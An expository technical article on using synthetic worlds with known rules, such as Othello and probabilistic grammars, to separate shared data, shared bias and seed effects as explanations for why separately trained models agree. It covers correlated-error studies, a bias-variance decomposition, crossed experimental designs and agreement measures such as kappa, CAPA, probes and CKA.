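# Synthetic worlds with known rules as tests of why independently trained models agree

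## Why agreement between models is hard to interpret

A synthetic world is a set of rules, fully known to the experimenter, that generates training data for a machine-learning model. The rules may be those of a board game, a grammar, a random process or a map. Researchers often build such worlds to study a single model, but they can also help researchers study why two separately trained models give the same answer or process an input in a similar way. Such agreement has proved hard to explain for models trained on ordinary text.

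### Training, seeds and representations

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights, which start out random. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that does come next. After many repetitions, the network's predictions follow the patterns of the text. Next-token training doesn't check whether a text is true, so if most documents in a corpus give the wrong year for a battle, the wrong year is the better prediction.

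Training also involves chance, because a random-number generator sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. The seed is the number that determines the generator's output. A developer who changes only the seed gets a second model with different weights, trained on the same text.

A network computes long lists of numbers, called internal activations, between its input and its output. The activations that a model produces for an input are its representation of that input. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, separate this engineering sense from the philosophical one, in which a mental state is about something in the world. Researchers who compare models use the engineering sense. Two models can agree in their answers, or they can agree in their representations, for instance when inputs with similar activations in one model also have similar activations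 in the other.

### How often language models make the same mistake

When two models agree on correct answers, an observer learns little about why they agree. Two models that each answer 90 percent of the questions correctly must both be right on at least 80 percent of them, however they were trained. Errors are more informative because there are usually several ways to be wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answer incorrectly. It uses the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard run at Stanford, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard hosted by the company Hugging Face. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would match a third of the time, but the average across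 pairs of models was 60 percent. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, chance would give about 13 percent and the average was 42 percent.

Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, share more of their errors than other pairs do. Pairs of more accurate models also share more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues control for company and architecture. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between the two models. A figure so close to 100 percent suggests a common origin, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

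Kim and colleagues point out that their measure, which compares agreement with chance, treats all wrong options alike, although some may be closer to the truth and so attract the better models. A question with one tempting wrong option would lead two models to the same error even if they had no training text in common. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate the measure, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as agreeing on an error.

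Newer models still tend to fail on the same questions. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The errors of models from different developers had an average correlation of 0.46 on a mixed set of questions and 0.38 on a harder set, only a little below the 0.53 and 0.40 for models from the same developer. This correlation measures whether two models fail on the same questions, which could be the difficult ones, and not whether they give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed on questions about the Colombian legal system, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right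 on 98.4 percent of the questions.

The pattern extends to models that judge which of two answers is better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that leading judge models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42 on one benchmark, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The paper adds that "the experiment does not identify the cause".

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

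In the best-known proposal about why models agree, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that neural networks are moving towards one common representation, whatever their training data and objective, and that it is a statistical model of the world behind the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real objects. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and models that learn from enough of them should recover the same objects.

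Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the more capable ones represent images more alike. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed its nearest neighbours according to the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours according to the language model, then measured the share of entries common to both lists. The share rose with the quality of the language model but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. They leave open whether this reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment.

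"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proposes three reasons why models converge. First, the more tasks a representation has to serve, the fewer representations will work. Second, a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best solution, if one exists. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks.

A derivation for an idealized world shows what the shared endpoint might be. This world is a sequence of discrete events, and a learner meets the events only through observations, such as images or sentences. Each event has exactly one observation and no two events share one. The learner has to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. To do so it gives every observation a vector *f*, and under mild conditions the best solution satisfies

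*f*(a) · *f*(b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ] + constant.

Here P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities. The logarithm, known as pointwise mutual information, is positive when a and b occur together more often than they would by chance. Since events and observations correspond one to one, the probabilities are the same for images, sentences and the events themselves. A learner that receives only images therefore ends up with the same table of similarities as one that receives only sentences.

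The learners come to agree on the statistics of their observations, and the proof needs the one-to-one assumption to conclude that they also agree about the world. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not hold for observations that lose information or contain randomness, and ordinary text does both. Some of their predictions also depend on training data that measure the world faithfully and from many sides.

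Other researchers have questioned whether similarity between models shows that they represent reality. Landau and Keren argue that the evidence is equally compatible with the weaker claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) dispute part of the evidence, arguing that larger models can score as more similar by chance. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) regard the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but see no consensus on what the models converge to.

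### Rival explanations

Suppose two neighbours both report that the town bridge will close on Monday. The reports sound the same however the neighbours arrived at the day, but how much the second adds to the first depends on where each came from. If each neighbour asked the engineer in charge, the second report adds something. If both read it in the same newspaper, the second adds almost nothing, because a misprint would mislead both. They might also have read different newspapers that reprinted the same mistaken notice from the council, or read nothing about the day and assumed Monday because roadworks usually begin on a Monday.

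Agreement between models has the same range of possible explanations. The models may have found the true structure of the world, as Huh and colleagues hold. The other explanations require distinguishing the data distribution from the sample, since "training data" can mean either. The data distribution is the probability of the generating process producing each possible example, including any systematic error in how the world is reported. The sample is the finite set of examples a model trains on.

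Any finite sample contains patterns that are present by chance and absent from the data distribution, and two models trained on the same sample can agree because both learned them. For example, a surname might occur in a corpus only beside the name of one town, although people with that surname live all over the country. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of a shared sample by training pairs of small image and language models that had anywhere from none to all of their training examples in common. Representations grew more alike as the overlap increased, with a few exceptions among the image-generating models. The two models in each pair always had the same architecture, and Li and colleagues draw no conclusion about models of commercial size.

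Models may agree because the process that generates their training data has a systematic error, as when a popular misconception recurs across thousands of unconnected web pages. Fresh data from the same distribution do not help, because every new sample contains the same error. Greater capability does not help either. Huh and colleagues expect larger models to mirror the biases of their data more accurately instead of exaggerating them, and two models that accurately mirror the same bias will agree on it.

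**Learner bias.** The architecture, the training method or a limited amount of data can push models towards certain solutions whatever the truth is. Huh and colleagues count one such bias, the tendency towards simple solutions, among the causes of convergence. This bias leads to the truth only if the truth is simple, which Huh and colleagues support by appealing to the view that the fundamental laws of nature are simple.

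Untrained networks give a rough idea of how much similarity the architecture alone produces, but the published results differ. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) used a common similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. Untrained language models scored 0.864 with one another and trained ones scored 0.612, so Usama and Chang infer that much of the apparent convergence comes from the architecture. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured whether the step from one input to another points in the same direction in both models. Untrained networks scored close to zero on this measure, and trained ones scored well above it. For now, how much agreement researchers attribute to the learner therefore depends on which score they use.

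Several of these causes can operate together. Bangachev and colleagues divide a representation into a signal common to all models, a bias from architecture and training, and noise from finite data. As evidence for the noise, they show that language models and text-embedding models align better on frequent words than on rare ones. Their account has no separate term for an error common to all the training data. It also treats noise as making models differ, which is reasonable when they are trained on different samples. But two models trained on the same sample are exposed to the same chance features, which can make them more alike. A calculation of variances makes this difference precise.

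### What natural text leaves unknown

Researchers commonly describe the models they compare as "independently trained". Shang and colleagues use the term for models that differ in architecture, objective, optimization and how their developers selected the data, but whose data do not necessarily come from separate sources. They write that full independence is "unattainable" at the scale of current models, since Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo all draw on overlapping web collections, including Common Crawl (a large public archive of web pages), GitHub, books and Wikipedia. They offer some evidence that this overlap does not fully explain why models agree, such as the agreement between vision models and language models, whose training data take different forms. But a photograph and its caption often come from the same web page. Shang and colleagues conclude that separating the effects of shared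 data from those of a shared world "remains an open question".

Determining why models agree requires two facts that are unavailable when the models are trained on natural text. The first is how much their training samples overlap. Li and colleagues established from published descriptions that GPT, Llama and PaLM all used material from Common Crawl, Wikipedia and collections of books. But these descriptions don't list the documents taken from each source, and outsiders have no such list for most commercial models. Even two corpora with no document in common may contain the same passage, because people copy and quote.

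The other missing fact is the data distribution, which Li and colleagues label "unknown" in the formal statement of their problem. A researcher with an answer key can establish that two models share a false belief about Colombian law, but cannot tell how often the process that produces legal text would state the falsehood without knowing the distribution. The researcher therefore cannot tell whether the models copied a widespread error, picked up an accident of one corpus, or made the mistake through a bias of their own. Researchers also cannot rerun the history of the web to get a second, separate sample from the same distribution.

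### Worlds with known rules

In a synthetic world, the experimenter writes the generating process and so knows the data distribution. The experimenter also controls how much the training samples overlap. Two models trained with different seeds on one sample form a same-sample pair. Two models trained on non-overlapping samples from the same distribution form a separate-sample pair, which is not strictly possible with natural text. The experimenter can also add a systematic error at a chosen rate and see whether both models reproduce it. However, synthetic worlds are less realistic, since they are far simpler than the world people write about.

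Researchers often use three kinds of synthetic world. In Othello, a board game on 64 squares, the rules determine the position of every disc after any sequence of moves, so researchers can train a model on lists of moves alone and then check whether its activations represent the board. A probabilistic grammar builds strings of symbols by applying rules with fixed probabilities, so the experimenter can calculate how likely each string is. Invented biographies give fictional people random birthplaces, employers and other details, so a model can learn these facts only from the texts the experimenter has written.

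## How a known world separates the causes of agreement

Comparing pairs of models trained on the same sample with pairs trained on separate samples shows how much of the agreement between models depends on shared examples. The comparison works only if the experimenter varies the sample while holding the world and the data distribution fixed.

### From the rules to a sample

In Othello the world is the set of rules, which fix the starting position, the legal moves and the discs that each move flips. The rules do not fix the training data, because a player can usually choose among several legal moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained networks of one design on two collections of games. One held 20 million games of random legal moves, and the other came from about 140,000 games between human championship players. Both collections follow the same rules,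 but their distributions differ because strong players avoid bad moves. The network trained on random games ranked an illegal move as most likely 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 5.17 percent for the network trained on championship games. The championship collection was also far smaller, so these figures cannot separate the effect of strategy from the effect of sample size.

Park (2026) writes in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* that most synthetic studies do not distinguish the world from the process that generates data about it. The study in that paper is designed to keep the two separate.

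The first move of an Othello game shows how a sample can differ from the distribution it is drawn from. Li, Hopkins and colleagues list Black's four legal openings as C5, D6, E3 and F4. A reflection or half-turn of the board maps any of them onto any other, so random play produces each with probability 0.25. A finite sample will rarely contain the four in equal numbers. If a move has probability *q*, its share of *n* games has a standard deviation of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). For *q* = 0.25, that is about 2.2 percentage points with 400 games, 0.3 points with 20,000 and 0.01 points with 20 million.

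Suppose that C5 opens 112 of the 400 games in one sample, or 28 percent, and 92 of the 400 in another, or 23 percent. Two models that reproduce the frequencies of the first sample agree that C5 has a probability of 0.28, and both are three points above the true value of 0.25. A model trained on the second sample gives 0.23, so even someone who does not know the true value can detect the sampling error by comparing the models. A larger sample reduces this error, but the possible games multiply with every move, so even among 20 million games most long sequences of moves occur once or never.

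### The crossed experiment

The experimenter fixes the rules and the process that generates examples, then calculates *q*, the probability that the process assigns to each possible continuation of a test input. The experimenter next draws several non-overlapping samples of equal size and trains several models on each, changing only the seed. If every sample gets the same list of seeds, the models form a grid, or crossed design, with a row for each sample and a column for each seed. A second architecture gets its own grid on the same samples, and all models receive the same test inputs. The experimenter compares models within a row (same-sample pairs), models that differ in both row and seed (separate-sample pairs), and each model with *q*.

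Johnson and Zhang (2023), in *Inconsistency, Instability, and Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Network Training*, ran grids of this kind on photographs. They trained eight networks on each of four disjoint sets of 4,000 CIFAR images, and four networks on each of four disjoint sets of 120,000 ImageNet images. They use "inconsistency" for the difference between models trained on the same data, and "instability" for the difference between the seed-averaged predictions from different training sets. When they raised the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, in one series of runs, inconsistency rose and instability hardly changed. The effect of the seed can therefore grow without the effect of the sample growing too. Johnson and Zhang wanted to predict how much worse a network performs on new images than on its training images, and they did not study why models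 agree. Photographs also have no known *q*, so they could not make the last comparison in the design.

### Splitting the error of a prediction

Take one test input and one possible continuation, such as the start of a game and the move C5. Let *f* be the probability that a model gives to this continuation, which depends on the sample S and the seed r. Let *m*(S) be the average of *f* over all seeds for one sample, and let *m* be the average of *m*(S) over all samples of the same size. The error of a single model is then a sum of three parts:

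*f* − *q* = (*f* − *m*(S)) + (*m*(S) − *m*) + (*m* − *q*).

The first part is the effect of the seed, which averages to zero within every sample. The second is the effect of the sample's quirks, which averages to zero across samples. The third is the same for every model. If we square the sum and average over seeds and samples, the cross-products vanish and leave

E(*f* − *q*)² = (*m* − *q*)² + Var_S(*m*(S)) + E_S(Var_r(*f*)).

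The terms on the right are the squared bias, the sampling variance and the seed variance. The sampling variance is the variance of the seed-averaged prediction across samples. The seed variance is the variance across seeds within a sample, averaged over samples. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) divide the variance of image classifiers in the same way in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*.

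The models in a same-sample pair share *m*(S), so their predictions differ only through the seed. Because the two seed effects are independent, the mean squared gap between the predictions is twice the seed variance. In a separate-sample pair, the sample effects are also independent, so the mean squared gap is twice the sum of the seed variance and the sampling variance. Subtracting the first gap from the second and halving the result gives the sampling variance, which is the effect of sampling quirks.

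The bias is the same for every model, so it cancels from both gaps. It includes every form of learner bias, even the effect of having too little data. If a rule takes 10,000 examples to learn and every sample contains 400, the models may all learn the same cruder pattern, even though no quirk of any one sample caused it. Someone who compares the models only with one another cannot detect this bias, however large it is.

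The separate-sample result assumes that the samples are independent. Successive stretches of a generator's output are independent, although in a small world they may share examples by chance. Removing these duplicates makes the samples slightly dependent, which matters little in a world with as many possible games as Othello.

### An example with all three terms

Suppose that, averaged over samples and seeds, models give C5 a probability of 0.31 instead of the true 0.25, so the bias is 0.06. Let the standard deviation be 0.04 across samples and 0.03 across seeds. The sampling variance is then 0.04² = 0.0016 and the seed variance is 0.03² = 0.0009.

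Same-sample pairs then have a mean squared gap of 2 × 0.0009 = 0.0018, and separate-sample pairs have one of 2 × (0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.0050. Half the difference is 0.0016, which recovers the sampling variance. The squared bias is 0.0036, more than either variance, and it has no effect on the two gaps. Changing the bias while leaving everything else alone makes this plain:

| Bias | Same-sample gap | Separate-sample gap | Mean squared error against *q* |
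|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 | 0.0025 |
| 0.06 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 | 0.0061 |
| 0.20 | 0.0018 | 0.0050 | 0.0425 |

A real grid has only a few samples and seeds, so its average prediction is uncertain. With four samples and eight seeds, the variance of the average is 0.0016/4 + 0.0009/32, or about 0.0004, so the standard deviation is about 0.02. The experimenter would find a bias of about 0.06, give or take 0.02. Eight samples with four seeds each would also take 32 models but would reduce the uncertainty to 0.015, because adding seeds does not average out the error particular to each sample.

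Measurements on real images suggest that these terms change with network width. Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks at each width, using ten training sets and ten seeds, and found that the seed variance fell as networks became wider while the sampling variance levelled off. Wide networks trained on the same sample should therefore agree closely, but much of that agreement may come from quirks of the sample. Neal and colleagues made their training sets by resampling one dataset with replacement, so the sets overlapped and probably differed less than fresh samples would have.

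*Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) offers a check on simulated data, where the answer is known. It estimates the seed variance from 50 networks trained on one simulated dataset, and the total variance from 50 networks trained on target values from fresh simulations. Separate estimates of the two components of variance added up to within about 10 percent of the true total. The fresh simulations changed only the targets, which is narrower than drawing a whole new sample.

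### Interactions and different architectures

A seed may raise a prediction when the model is trained on one sample and lower it when the model is trained on another. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* (2022) separates the variance due to this interaction from the variance due to the dataset and that due to the initial weights. In the formula above, the interaction is part of the seed variance, because it makes models differ even when they are trained on the same sample.

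The crossed grid can separate a general seed effect from an interaction between seed and sample. Models with the same seed but different samples differ by twice the sum of the sampling variance and the interaction. Comparing them with ordinary separate-sample pairs, which differ in both sample and seed, isolates the part of the seed's effect that is the same on every sample. This is why every sample uses the same list of seeds. If each sample had its own seeds, the experimenter could still measure sampling quirks but could not tell a general seed effect from an interaction.

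A comparison between architectures can reveal part of the bias. Suppose that models of type A have a bias of 0.06 and models of type B have a bias of −0.02. The squared difference, 0.08² = 0.0064, appears in every gap between an A model and a B model, whether or not they have the same sample. If both types have a bias of 0.06, the difference is zero and the comparison does not reveal the shared bias. Adding architectures therefore helps only to the extent that their biases differ.

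We can also measure the gap between the two architectures when they train on the same sample and when they train on separate samples. Half the difference between these two gaps is the covariance of their sampling effects, which measures how far the architectures pick up the same quirks of the data. A value near zero would mean that a quirk that misleads one architecture tends not to mislead the other in the same direction.

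### Why the bias needs a known distribution

Studies of real images estimate the bias without knowing *q*. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020), Yang, Yu and colleagues trained networks on two disjoint halves of CIFAR-10 and estimated the total variance as half the squared difference between the networks' predictions. They subtracted this from the measured error and treated the rest as squared bias. The bias was typically larger than the variance, so most of the error was of a kind that comparisons between models cannot detect.

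Such studies measure error as the distance between a model's predictions and the labels of individual images. Neal and colleagues, who also use labels, acknowledge that this assumes the labels contain no noise. The assumption is tolerable when almost everyone would label a photograph the same way, but it fails for a random process. Suppose an observer records each Othello game as 1 if it opens with C5 and 0 otherwise. A model that correctly predicts 0.25 will still have a mean squared error of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 against these records. A model with a bias of 0.06 would appear to have a squared bias of 0.1911 instead of 0.0036. An experimenter who knows *q* can avoid this error by comparing the prediction with 0.25 directly.

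### When the data misreport the world

A model that matches the data distribution *q* perfectly may still be wrong about the world. To test whether their network had merely memorized sequences, Li, Hopkins and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from a training set of 20 million Othello games. In the remaining games, C5 has probability 0 as an opening and each of the other three openings has probability 1/3, although the rules still allow C5. Every model that learned this distribution would treat C5 as an impossible opening, whichever sample it was trained on.

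Let *w* be the probability that the experimenter takes to describe the world, here 0.25 for random play under the full rules. The distance from the average prediction to the world has two parts:

*m* − *w* = (*m* − *q*) + (*q* − *w*).

The second part is the reporting error. To get the mean squared error against the world, the experimenter squares this whole sum and adds the same two variances as before. The two parts can offset each other. If the models have a bias of 0.06, they give C5 a probability of 0.06, while an unbiased model gives 0. The bias moves them further from the data distribution but reduces their squared distance from the world from 0.0625 to 0.0361. A tendency to treat similar moves alike would have this effect, and someone who checked the models only against *q* would count it as a fault.

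Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that the top prediction of the network trained without C5 games was illegal only 0.02 percent of the time in their test. They take this as evidence against memorization, since none of the test sequences had occurred in training. The figure measures only whether the top prediction is legal, so a network can score well while still assigning C5 zero probability at the start of a game.

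### Where the exact split stops

The formula applies to squared distance at one sample size. Yang and colleagues split their 50,000-image dataset in half to get two training sets, so their estimates describe networks trained on 25,000 images. More data usually reduces the sampling variance, and it may also reduce the bias if part of the bias came from having too few examples. Measuring how agreement changes with the amount of data therefore requires repeating the grid at each size.

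Training length also matters. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025), Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart found that generative models trained on non-overlapping samples from a known grammar gave similar outputs until they began to memorize.

Many studies record only each model's top answer. The error rate of top answers does not split into a squared bias and two variances, and the rate at which top answers match cannot stand in for a squared gap. In Othello, for example, two excellent models might give each of the four openings a probability within 0.001 of 0.25. If the remaining differences were random, the models' top answers would match only about a quarter of the time, whereas two poor models that both favoured C5 with a probability of 0.31 would match every time.

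*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) measured how often image classifiers gave different top answers when they differed in their initial weights, the order of their training examples, the examples themselves, or both weights and examples. Models trained on separate data disagreed about as often as a single model was wrong, or up to about a tenth more often. Models trained on the same data disagreed only slightly less, at roughly three quarters of the error rate or more. This small difference does not establish that the sample had almost no effect on the predictions, because a small change in two nearly equal probabilities can reverse the top answer, while a large change elsewhere may leave it the same.

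Jiang and colleagues prove that the disagreement rate equals the error rate, on average, if the models are well calibrated as a group. In a calibrated group, answers that receive 70 percent of the models' votes are correct 70 percent of the time. This condition rules out a strong shared error, because models that all gave the same wrong answer would never disagree but would always be wrong.

### Controls

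The grid compares two extremes, samples that are identical and samples with no example in common. Intermediate amounts of overlap turn the shared data into a dose. For a learner that simply reproduces the frequencies in its sample, apart from an independent effect of the seed, sharing a fraction *a* of the examples reduces the sampling part of the gap in proportion:

mean squared gap = 2 × seed variance + 2(1 − *a*) × sampling variance.

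With the variances from the example, the gap falls from 0.0050 with no shared examples to 0.0034 with half shared and 0.0018 with all shared. For neural networks, the gap may not fall in a straight line, but a steady fall would be hard to explain as an accidental difference between the two ends of the grid.

The overlap experiments of Li and colleagues come close to this design. They kept the size of the dataset constant and repeated each comparison with ten seeds for image models and six for language models, but without a known *q* they could not measure a shared bias. Similarity rose with overlap, but it also rose with how much the models' labels had in common. Models trained on identical images had more similar representations when, for instance, both sets of labels included the shape in the picture. A test of shared examples therefore has to hold the task constant.

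Two models trained on Othello might agree because both learned the rules, or because both have the same architecture and process sequences of moves on the same 64 squares. An experimenter can test this by changing the rules and keeping the rest as similar as possible. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) built suitable variants of Othello in *MetaOthello*. In the variant closest to the standard game, the starting position and the test for a legal move are the same, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a captured line. The two games therefore diverge only when a player captures a line of three or more discs.

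If a model of the standard game resembles a model of the variant as much as it resembles another model of the standard game, the similarity does not depend on the rule that changed. The comparison is most informative for sequences of moves that are legal in both games but lead to different boards. An average over all positions would include many early ones where the two sets of rules give the same result.

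Chawla and colleagues also ran the reverse control, keeping the rules the same but scrambling the tokens that stand for the squares. They trained one network on both versions and looked for the directions in its activations that correspond to the state of each square. The directions for the two versions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.03, no better than chance. After a rotation that aligned one set with the other, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned the same way. All of these comparisons show that rules and surface form can be varied separately. Because each was made within a single network trained on two games, they don't show how alike separately trained networks would be.

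Untrained networks show how much similarity the architecture produces, and they also give a baseline for tests against the rules. Li, Hopkins and colleagues included an untrained network in their Othello study, and its top prediction was illegal 93.29 percent of the time. They also trained probes, small classifiers that read the state of each square from a network's activations. Always guessing that a square was empty would give an error rate of about 47 percent. A linear probe, the simplest kind, had an error rate of 20.4 percent on the best layer of the trained network and 26.7 percent on the untrained network, so most of the improvement over guessing did not require training. Random weights preserve some information about the moves, and a probe can use it. With a more flexible probe, the best error rates were 1.7 percent for the trained network and 25.4 percent for the untrained one, a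 difference that the architecture and the inputs alone cannot explain.

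## Measuring agreement between models and with the rules

Besides measuring the squared gaps between probabilities, researchers compare models' answers or activations. Two networks' activations can encode the same information in different coordinates. Most of the formulas for these comparisons can give a high score for the wrong reason.

### Agreement between answers

Top-answer agreement is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer. It can be high simply because both models are accurate. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of a set of two-choice questions correctly, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of the questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. Because each question has only one wrong option, they also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 82 percent in total. If each model were right half the time,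 with errors still independent, they would agree on only 50 percent.

Cohen's kappa, a score from research on how far human raters agree, subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

The expected agreement depends on how often each rater uses each category. If "yes" is the right answer to half the questions, and both models err equally often in each direction, each answers "yes" half the time. The expected agreement is then 0.5 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.64, which looks like strong evidence of a link between the models even though their errors are independent. Kappa corrects for how often the models use each category but not for their accuracy. It is also poorly suited to multiple-choice tests, where the order of the options is arbitrary, so a preference for option A has no meaning.

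Error consistency uses the same formula but counts the questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. For accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the expected share is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). In the example this is 0.82, so the score is correctly 0. However, two models that fail on the same questions get a score of 1 even if they always choose different wrong options.

Kim, Garg and colleagues avoided that problem by counting matching answers only among the questions that both models missed. With *k* options, random errors would match at a rate of 1/(*k* − 1). Two wrong answers to a two-choice question always match, so the measure needs at least three options. It also leaves out how often the models fail together. Two independent models with 90 percent accuracy would both fail on about ten questions in a thousand, and the estimate would use only those ten.

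Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a score that corrects for accuracy, treats different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the models' probabilities. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It puts new quantities into the formula for kappa:

observed = average over questions of Σ *p*₁(*o*) *p*₂(*o*)

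expected = *p̄*₁*p̄*₂ + (1 − *p̄*₁)(1 − *p̄*₂) × average of 1/(*k* − 1).

Here *p*₁(*o*) is the first model's probability for option *o*, the sum runs over the options, and *p̄*₁ is the first model's average probability for the correct option. The observed term is the rate at which the models' answers would match if each model sampled its answers from its own probabilities.

An example from the paper has two questions with two options each. One model gives the first option a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right on the first question and wrong on the second. The observed agreement is 0.61. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.21. Error consistency would be 1, because both models' top answers are right on the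 first question and wrong on the second.

CAPA counts uncertainty as disagreement, which is a drawback in worlds that contain randomness. Two identical models that give 0.5 to both options of every question score 0, even if 0.5 is the true probability. CAPA also needs a correct option, which a random process does not have.

Both CAPA and error consistency assume that all questions are equally hard. Suppose both models always answer half the questions correctly, and on the other half each is independently right 80 percent of the time. Their accuracy is still 90 percent, but they now agree on 84 percent of the questions, and error consistency rises from 0 to 0.11 only because both models find the same questions hard.

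Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 language models from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they doubt that difficulty explains the trend, but they leave its cause open. They also had nine models judge free-text answers, and the judges gave higher marks to models with mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between similarity and marks remained after controlling for accuracy, ranging from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges.

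### Distance from the true distribution

An experimenter who knows the true probabilities *q* can compare each model with them directly. Two common measures are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Hellinger distance. For a model that gives probability *f*(*y*) to each continuation *y*, they are

KL(*q*, *f*) = Σ *q*(*y*) log [*q*(*y*)/*f*(*y*)]

*H*²(*q*, *f*) = ½ Σ (√*q*(*y*) − √*f*(*y*))².

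The experimenter averages either the KL divergence or the Hellinger distance over many test inputs. KL divergence suits next-token models because their average training loss equals the unavoidable uncertainty of the data plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. It depends on the order of the two distributions, and it is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that can happen. The Hellinger distance is symmetric and runs from 0 to 1.

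The KL divergence from random play under the full rules to a model that perfectly learned the Othello data without C5 games is infinite, because the model gives C5 a probability of 0, but the Hellinger distance between them is 0.37. The Hellinger distance also suits the crossed experiment. Its square is half the squared distance between the square roots of the two lists of probabilities, so the split into bias, sampling variance and seed variance still holds exactly if the experimenter replaces every probability with its square root.

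Neither measure gives the direction of an error. A model that gives C5 a probability of 0.31 and one that gives it 0.19 are both 0.06 away from the truth, but their errors are opposite. To find out whether two models err in the same direction, the experimenter can multiply their errors and average the product over many pairs of models:

average of (*f*₁ − *q*)(*f*₂ − *q*).

In a separate-sample pair, the effects of seed and sample are independent and average out, leaving the squared bias. In a same-sample pair, the sampling variance also remains. With the earlier figures for C5, the averages would be 0.0036 for separate-sample pairs and 0.0052 for same-sample pairs. A clearly positive average across separate-sample pairs therefore shows an error that neither the seeds nor the chance features of one sample can explain.

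Researchers can also use the rules for cruder checks, such as measuring the share of a model's completions that are correct or testing whether it treats different move orders alike when they lead to the same position.

### Probes

Let *z* be the known quantity that a probe should read, such as the state of a square, and let *h*(*x*) be the list of activations for input *x*. A linear probe predicts *z* as *W h*(*x*) + *b*, and the experimenter chooses *W* and *b* to minimize

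Σ loss(*z*, *W h*(*x*) + *b*)

over one set of inputs, then measures the error on another. Everything in the representation apart from *z* has no bearing on the result. Two networks can therefore give equally accurate probes while differing in every other respect, and they may hold *z* along different directions. Fitting a probe to one network and applying it to the other is a stricter test, though the experimenter must first align the two sets of activations.

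Probe results can be misleading. A flexible probe may calculate *z* from the inputs itself, which is why the untrained Othello network was a necessary baseline. A probe may also find information that the network never uses in its predictions.

Correlated quantities are also hard to tell apart. Landau and Keren draw on an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone cannot show whether the state stands for dogs or for something broader. They direct the argument at similarity scores, but it also applies to probes. In games between strong Othello players, a probe for the likely winner might instead respond to who holds the corners. In a synthetic world, the experimenter can separate the two by generating positions in which the player with more corners is losing.

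### Procrustes alignment and CKA

Other measures compare two representations without reference to any known quantity. For each network, the experimenter puts the activations for the same *n* inputs into a table with one row per input, and subtracts the mean of each column. Call the tables *X* and *Y*. Procrustes alignment rotates or reflects one set of points to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance:

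*d*² = minimum over *Q* of ‖*X* − *YQ*‖².

*Q* ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. This form requires tables of equal width, and researchers usually rescale both first so that overall size does not affect the result.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, needs no explicit rotation. Its linear form is

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖).

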